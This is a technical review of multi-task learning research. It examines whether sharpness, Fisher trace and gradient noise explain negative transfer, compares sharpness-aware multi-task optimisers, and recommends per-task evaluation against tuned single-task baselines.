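Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, trained image classifiers with different learning rates and recorded Tr(F) during the first two to seven epochs. Runs with a small learning rate had an early spike in Tr(F), the "explosion" of the title, and ended with worse test accuracy. This fits the stability limit on curvature, 2/η. A Wide ResNet did best at a learning rate of η = 0.0316, where the limit is about 63. At η = 0.001, the limit is 2,000, so training can enter much more sharply curved regions before it becomes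 unstable.

To test whether the spike causes the poor accuracy, they penalised it. Their Fisher penalty is the squared length of the batch gradient, computed with labels drawn from the model. They added it to runs whose learning rate was 10 to 30 times smaller than the best one. Without the penalty, these runs reached about 100% training accuracy, but their test accuracy was up to 9 points lower than at the best learning rate. A small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 scored 76.9% at its best learning rate, 71.3% at the small one, and 79.7% at the small one with the Fisher penalty. Penalising the ordinary batch gradient instead, as in the modified loss that SGD effectively minimises, gave 75.7%. The Fisher penalty did better than this alternative in four of five settings.

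Starting the penalty late in training left much of the lost accuracy unrecovered. In another experiment, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained two networks for 20 epochs, one with strong regularisation and a low Tr(F), the other with weak regularisation and a high Tr(F). They then continued training each with the same weak regularisation, using eight random seeds. The runs that started from the low-Tr(F) network ended in flatter minima.

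Penalising gradient size helps partly by slowing memorisation. Examples with wrong labels had larger gradients than correctly labelled ones, so the penalty slows learning on them more. With 25% of CIFAR-100 labels randomised, the penalty raised a VGG-11 network's accuracy from 41.7% to 60.2%. It also slowed learning on correctly labelled examples. All the experiments were on images.

### Whether the three properties explain transfer

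An explanation of transfer should predict which tasks joint training helps and which it hurts. If high sharpness causes negative transfer, joint training should lead to sharper solutions for the tasks it hurts and flatter solutions for the tasks it helps.

Mueller and colleagues measured the properties at similar losses because gradients shrink as the loss falls. They compared sharpness and tr(C) near the end of training, over a range of losses that both runs reached, and Tr(F) early in training. Their sharpness measure is the largest rise in a batch's loss when each parameter can change by up to 0.1% of its own size, which avoids the rescaling objection to flatness. They estimated tr(C) from the fact that a batch's squared gradient length is, on average, ‖∇L‖² + tr(C)/B, where B is the batch size. For example, if the average is 5 for batches of 16 and 2 for batches of 256, then tr(C) is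 (5 − 2)/(1/16 − 1/256), or about 51.

The table shows the multi-task value minus the single-task value for some of the tasks. The first five are from CIFAR-100, scored by test accuracy, and the last two are from CelebA, scored by test F1, which balances false alarms against misses. Some differences in the last two columns are within the variation between seeds.

| Task | Test score | Sharpness | Early Tr(F) | tr(C) |
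|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit and vegetables | −8.8 | +0.17 | +8 | +790 |
| Outdoor scenes | −5.1 | +0.13 | −46 | +697 |
| Medium mammals | −2.9 | +0.05 | +31 | +10.9 |
| Fish | +3.5 | +0.05 | +19 | +10.8 |
| Large herbivores | +3.9 | +0.05 | +50 | +11.1 |
| Blurry photograph | −2.7 | +0.31 | +2.2 | +90 |
| Double chin | +5.3 | +0.33 | +0.5 | +34 |

Joint training made the solution sharper for every CIFAR-100 task in the comparison, whether accuracy on the task rose or fell. Medium mammals and large herbivores had nearly the same increases in sharpness and tr(C), but one lost 2.9 points and the other gained 3.9. On FashionMTL, both joint networks matched or improved on the single-task network in all three properties, but one of them was less accurate.

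Requiring the signs to match is a strict test, because a property that rises for every task could still rise most for the tasks that lose the most accuracy. In the table, the two tasks that lost the most accuracy, fruit and vegetables and outdoor scenes, also had by far the largest increases in sharpness and tr(C). Across the seven CIFAR-100 tasks that Mueller and colleagues list, the correlation between the change in sharpness and the change in accuracy is about −0.7, but this depends entirely on those two tasks. Among the other five, the correlation is positive. Sharpness might therefore help to detect severe negative transfer, but seven tasks are too few to establish this.

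### What specialised optimisers changed

The same method can show whether specialised optimisers help for the reason their designers gave. Mueller and colleagues compared MGDA, GradNorm and PCGrad with minimising the plain sum of task losses on CIFAR-100, Cityscapes and a set of three simple image tasks (digits, letters and clothing). For each task whose test performance changed, they checked whether the lowest training loss, sharpness, tr(C) and early Tr(F) changed in the same direction.

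None of the four did so consistently for any optimiser. The optimisers often finished with a higher training loss than the plain sum, and the tasks whose loss they lowered did not reliably do better on test data. PCGrad significantly changed the accuracy of only four CIFAR-100 tasks. All four tasks had a higher training loss, lower sharpness and lower Fisher trace than under the plain sum, but accuracy rose for some and fell for others.

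This weakens Kurin and colleagues' regularisation account, in which these optimisers help by stopping before the loss is fully minimised. Several runs did stop before that point, but this had little relation to whether the task improved.

### Conflict between gradients

The comparison may be unfair because joint training takes the network to regions that single-task training never visits. Mueller and colleagues therefore also compared multi-task runs with each other. They trained each of three CIFAR-100 tasks (flowers, fish and a group of vehicles) with 1, 4, 9 or 19 randomly chosen other tasks. They measured conflict by the cosine between the target task's gradient and the summed gradient. A lower cosine means more conflict.

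More conflict correlated with higher sharpness, tr(C) and early Tr(F), with correlations between 0.59 and 0.83, but not with lower test accuracy. For flowers and vehicles, the correlations between conflict and accuracy were about 0.2, indistinguishable from zero here. For fish, more conflict correlated with better accuracy (0.76), and the combination with the most conflict gave the best result.

Part of this probably comes from the measure, which, like Gama and Grassi's, falls as the number of tasks rises, even without conflict. For perpendicular gradients of equal length, it would fall from 0.71 with one other task to 0.22 with nineteen, and the measured values ran from about 0.2 to 0.8. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of conflict from that of the number of tasks. Fish has only 2,500 images of its own, so it may simply have benefited from an encoder that had seen more.

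*Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) offers another reason why conflict failed to predict accuracy. It argues that gradient similarity reveals how tasks are related only if their training examples overlap by more than about 30%. Otherwise, the gradients may differ because the inputs differ. When the overlap was large enough, similarity predicted the benefit of joint training with a correlation of 0.71. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, each image belongs to only one task, so the overlap is zero. Repeating the experiment on CelebA, where every photograph has all 40 labels, would be a fairer test of whether conflict matters.

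Conflict may also be less common in large language models. *PiKE* (2025) reports that the gradients of different tasks rarely oppose the overall gradient in large-scale training, and are usually aligned or close to perpendicular. Using an optimiser that removes conflicts would then make little difference.

### Sharpness-aware multi-task training

These results seem to clash with methods that look for flat solutions in multi-task training and report clear gains. In work presented at the ICCV computer vision conference in 2025, Phan, Tran and colleagues, in *Beyond Losses Reweighting*, combined sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) with existing multi-task optimisers. Each step works as follows:

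1. Compute each task's gradient.
2. For each task, move the parameters a short distance uphill on that task's loss and compute its gradient there.
3. Subtract the gradient in step 1 from the one in step 2. The difference points towards higher sharpness for that task.
4. Combine the ordinary gradients with an optimiser such as MGDA, and separately combine the differences in the same way.
5. Add the two results and take a step against them.

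Combining the two parts of the SAM gradients separately gave better results than combining the gradients directly. On Cityscapes, MGDA without SAM was 44% worse than separate networks. It was 6.4% worse when Phan and colleagues combined the SAM gradients directly, and 0.7% worse when they combined the two parts separately. On CelebA, the method cut PCGrad's average error from 8.69% to 8.23%, compared with 8.77% for separate networks trained without SAM.

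They also trained separate networks with SAM on NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes with three tasks. The table gives the average change in performance relative to separate networks trained without SAM, so positive numbers mean better performance.

| Training | Without SAM | With SAM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 0% | +3.2% | 3.2 |
| Plain sum | −5.6% | −1.7% | 3.9 |
| PCGrad | −4.0% | −3.1% | 0.8 |
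| MGDA | −1.4% | +0.3% | 1.7 |
| CAGrad | −0.2% | +3.8% | 4.0 |
| IMTL | +0.8% | +4.8% | 4.0 |

SAM improved separate networks by 3.2 points and joint networks by 0.8 to 4.0 points. Most of the gain in joint networks therefore comes from SAM's ordinary benefit rather than from less negative transfer. IMTL's lead over separate training was 0.8 points without SAM and about 1.6 when both used it. Phan and colleagues take the table as evidence that their gains exceed those of single-task SAM. This is true for the best two methods, but only by a small margin.

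The two studies are compatible because they address different questions. Mueller and colleagues asked whether changes in sharpness explain why some tasks gain from joint training while others lose, whereas Phan and colleagues asked whether a flatness-seeking optimiser improves a network on a fixed set of tasks. SAM can raise every task's performance without changing which tasks do better when trained alone.

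A second result from the same group supports this reading. With ordinary training on two-task images, the share of batches with conflicting gradients rose above 50%, whereas with the flatness-seeking method it fell towards zero. An earlier version of the work, *Improving Multi-task Learning via Seeking Task-based Flat Regions* (Phan, Tran and colleagues, 2025), identifies the dataset as MultiFashion+MNIST, where one task is to classify a digit and the other an item of clothing. A little negative transfer remained, as the best joint network there reached 93.54% accuracy, compared with 93.91% for separate networks trained without SAM.

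*SAMO* (Ban, Subramani and Ji, 2025) reduces computation by replacing most of the extra gradient calculations with estimates from forward passes, which only evaluate the loss. The paper also reports accuracy and sharpness, measured by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, on eight CelebA tasks. After five epochs, the eigenvalue was 128 with SAM and 236 without, but accuracy was slightly lower with SAM, at 67.6% compared with 67.8%. After ten epochs, the eigenvalue was 155 with SAM and 494 without, and accuracy was higher with SAM, at 76.4% compared with 75.0%.

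On Office-Home, Ban and colleagues' method raised average accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.5 points. Its best result, 77.7%, was below the 80.0% of separate networks. Ban and colleagues used a network pretrained on ImageNet, and they suspect that gradient conflict was not the problem in that case.

### Gradient noise from mixing tasks

None of these studies separates the noise within a task from the differences between tasks. The following is an inference from the definition of covariance, not an experimental result.

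Suppose that training examples come from K equally common tasks, that task k has average gradient g_k and covariance C_k, and that ḡ is the mean of the g_k. If SGD draws batches at random from the pooled data, the per-example covariance is

C = average of C_k + average of (g_k − ḡ)(g_k − ḡ)ᵀ.

The second term exists only because the tasks have different minima. For example, two tasks might share one parameter θ, trained with the loss ½(θ − x)² on the numbers 1, 2 and 3 in one task and 7, 8 and 9 in the other. The curvature is 1 and the joint minimum is θ = 5, where the six gradients are 4, 3, 2, −2, −3 and −4. Their variance is 9.67, of which 0.67 comes from variation within the tasks and 9 from the difference between them.

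How much this affects the parameters depends on how the batches are built. The table gives the gradient variance at θ = 5 for batches of 32.

| Batch | Variance of the batch gradient |
|---|---|
| 16 examples from each task | 0.021 |
| 32 examples at random from the pooled data | 0.30 |
| 32 examples from one task, chosen at random | 9.02 |

The training loss at θ = 5 is the same in all three cases, but the noise differs by a factor of over 400. Changing how batches are mixed therefore changes the strength of any implicit regularisation, even if η, B and the task weights stay the same. SGD effectively minimises a modified loss, whose extra term penalises solutions where the task gradients disagree. Randomly mixed batches may therefore already push a network mildly towards less conflict between tasks.

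The extra term also distorts estimates of the generalisation gap. With 500 examples from each task, the gap in this example is 0.67/1,000 = 0.00067, because the mix of tasks is the same in the training and test data. Putting the pooled covariance into Takeuchi's formula would give 0.0097, more than 14 times the actual gap. To predict performance on new examples of the same tasks, the formula should use the noise within each task.

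The shared encoder receives gradient noise from every task, even when batches are perfectly balanced. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2022) found in *The Importance of Temperature in Multi-Task Optimization* that different tasks generalised best at different noise levels, and that a badly chosen temperature η/B can cause negative transfer. A single temperature for the whole network may therefore suit some tasks and not others, even when their gradients do not conflict. Reweighting tasks also changes their noise, because the variance of a task's noise grows with the square of its weight. *MaxGNR* (2023) uses a similar idea, setting the task weights to maximise the gradient-to-noise ratio.

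### How far the findings reach

Mueller and colleagues mostly trained small networks, a LeNet and a ResNet-18, along with a 2019-era language model for GLUE. They tuned the learning rate and batch size, but always used Adam with a constant learning rate. The theory that SGD favours low gradient noise, measured by tr(C), doesn't carry over to Adam, whose implicit penalty can have the opposite sign. Their results are therefore stronger evidence about how people train multi-task networks than about that theory. For regression tasks, they also had to compute the Fisher trace with the real labels, so it measures noise and not curvature.

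The study rules out only three optimisation-based explanations, and most of its evidence is comparative or correlational. Its only direct interventions were changes to the optimiser or the set of tasks, which alter many things at once. A more informative experiment would hold the tasks fixed and penalise sharpness or Tr(F) for the tasks that do worse under multi-task training, as Jastrzębski and colleagues did for single tasks.

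Some later theory suggests why multi-task training can improve generalisation while raising the training loss. Alrashdi, Dhifallah and Sifaou (2026), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Multi-Task Learning*, proved that for a simple one-layer model, in the limit of very large problems, combining related tasks is equivalent to adding regularisation terms that improve generalisation. In their simulations, combining tasks also delayed double descent. Regularisation normally raises the training loss, so the result is consistent with the joint networks that had a higher training loss but did better on test data. It doesn't explain why joint training makes other tasks do worse.

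### What to measure instead of the summed loss

The most useful comparison is between each task's test performance, in its own units, and that of a network trained on that task alone. The single-task network's learning rate, batch size and regularisation need to be tuned as carefully as the joint network's. If the joint network uses SAM, the single-task networks should too, as the NYUv2 table shows. An average can hide differences between tasks. The seven CIFAR-100 tasks lost 1.3 points on average, but three gained about 3.5 points or more, so one could train those three jointly and the others alone.

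Since transfer tends to appear early, short runs may be enough to reject a bad combination of tasks. Plotting each task's validation performance against its training loss, for the joint and the single-task run, shows whether joint training helps at equal loss. The final choice still needs full runs with several seeds, because Mueller and colleagues mainly plotted tasks with large positive or negative transfer, and smaller effects would be harder to see.

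Varying the amount of data also helps. *Characterization of Transfer Using Multi-task Learning Curves* (2025) argues for plotting performance against the number of training examples, because these curves are more regular than those from a single training run. For example, *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) trained a network to predict hardness, with about 800 examples, alongside electrical resistivity. The table shows how well the network predicted hardness as the amount of resistivity data increased. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction.

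| Resistivity examples | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 | 52,388 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² for hardness | 0.830 | 0.866 | 0.845 | 0.756 | 0.668 |

Joint training seems to do poorly with all the data, but it works much better with 5,000 resistivity examples. The study's explanation is that the task gradients were nearly perpendicular. This is a weak explanation, because a small step along one of two perpendicular gradients barely changes the other task's loss. The data imbalance is a more likely cause, since the network trained on 65 resistivity examples for each hardness example. Limiting the larger dataset or raising the weight on hardness would test this.

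It is worth recording how the batches mix the tasks, and tuning the temperature for the joint run rather than copying it from single-task training. Sharpness, gradient conflict and the Fisher trace can help diagnose a run that has gone wrong, but they are poor substitutes for held-out data when deciding which tasks to train together.
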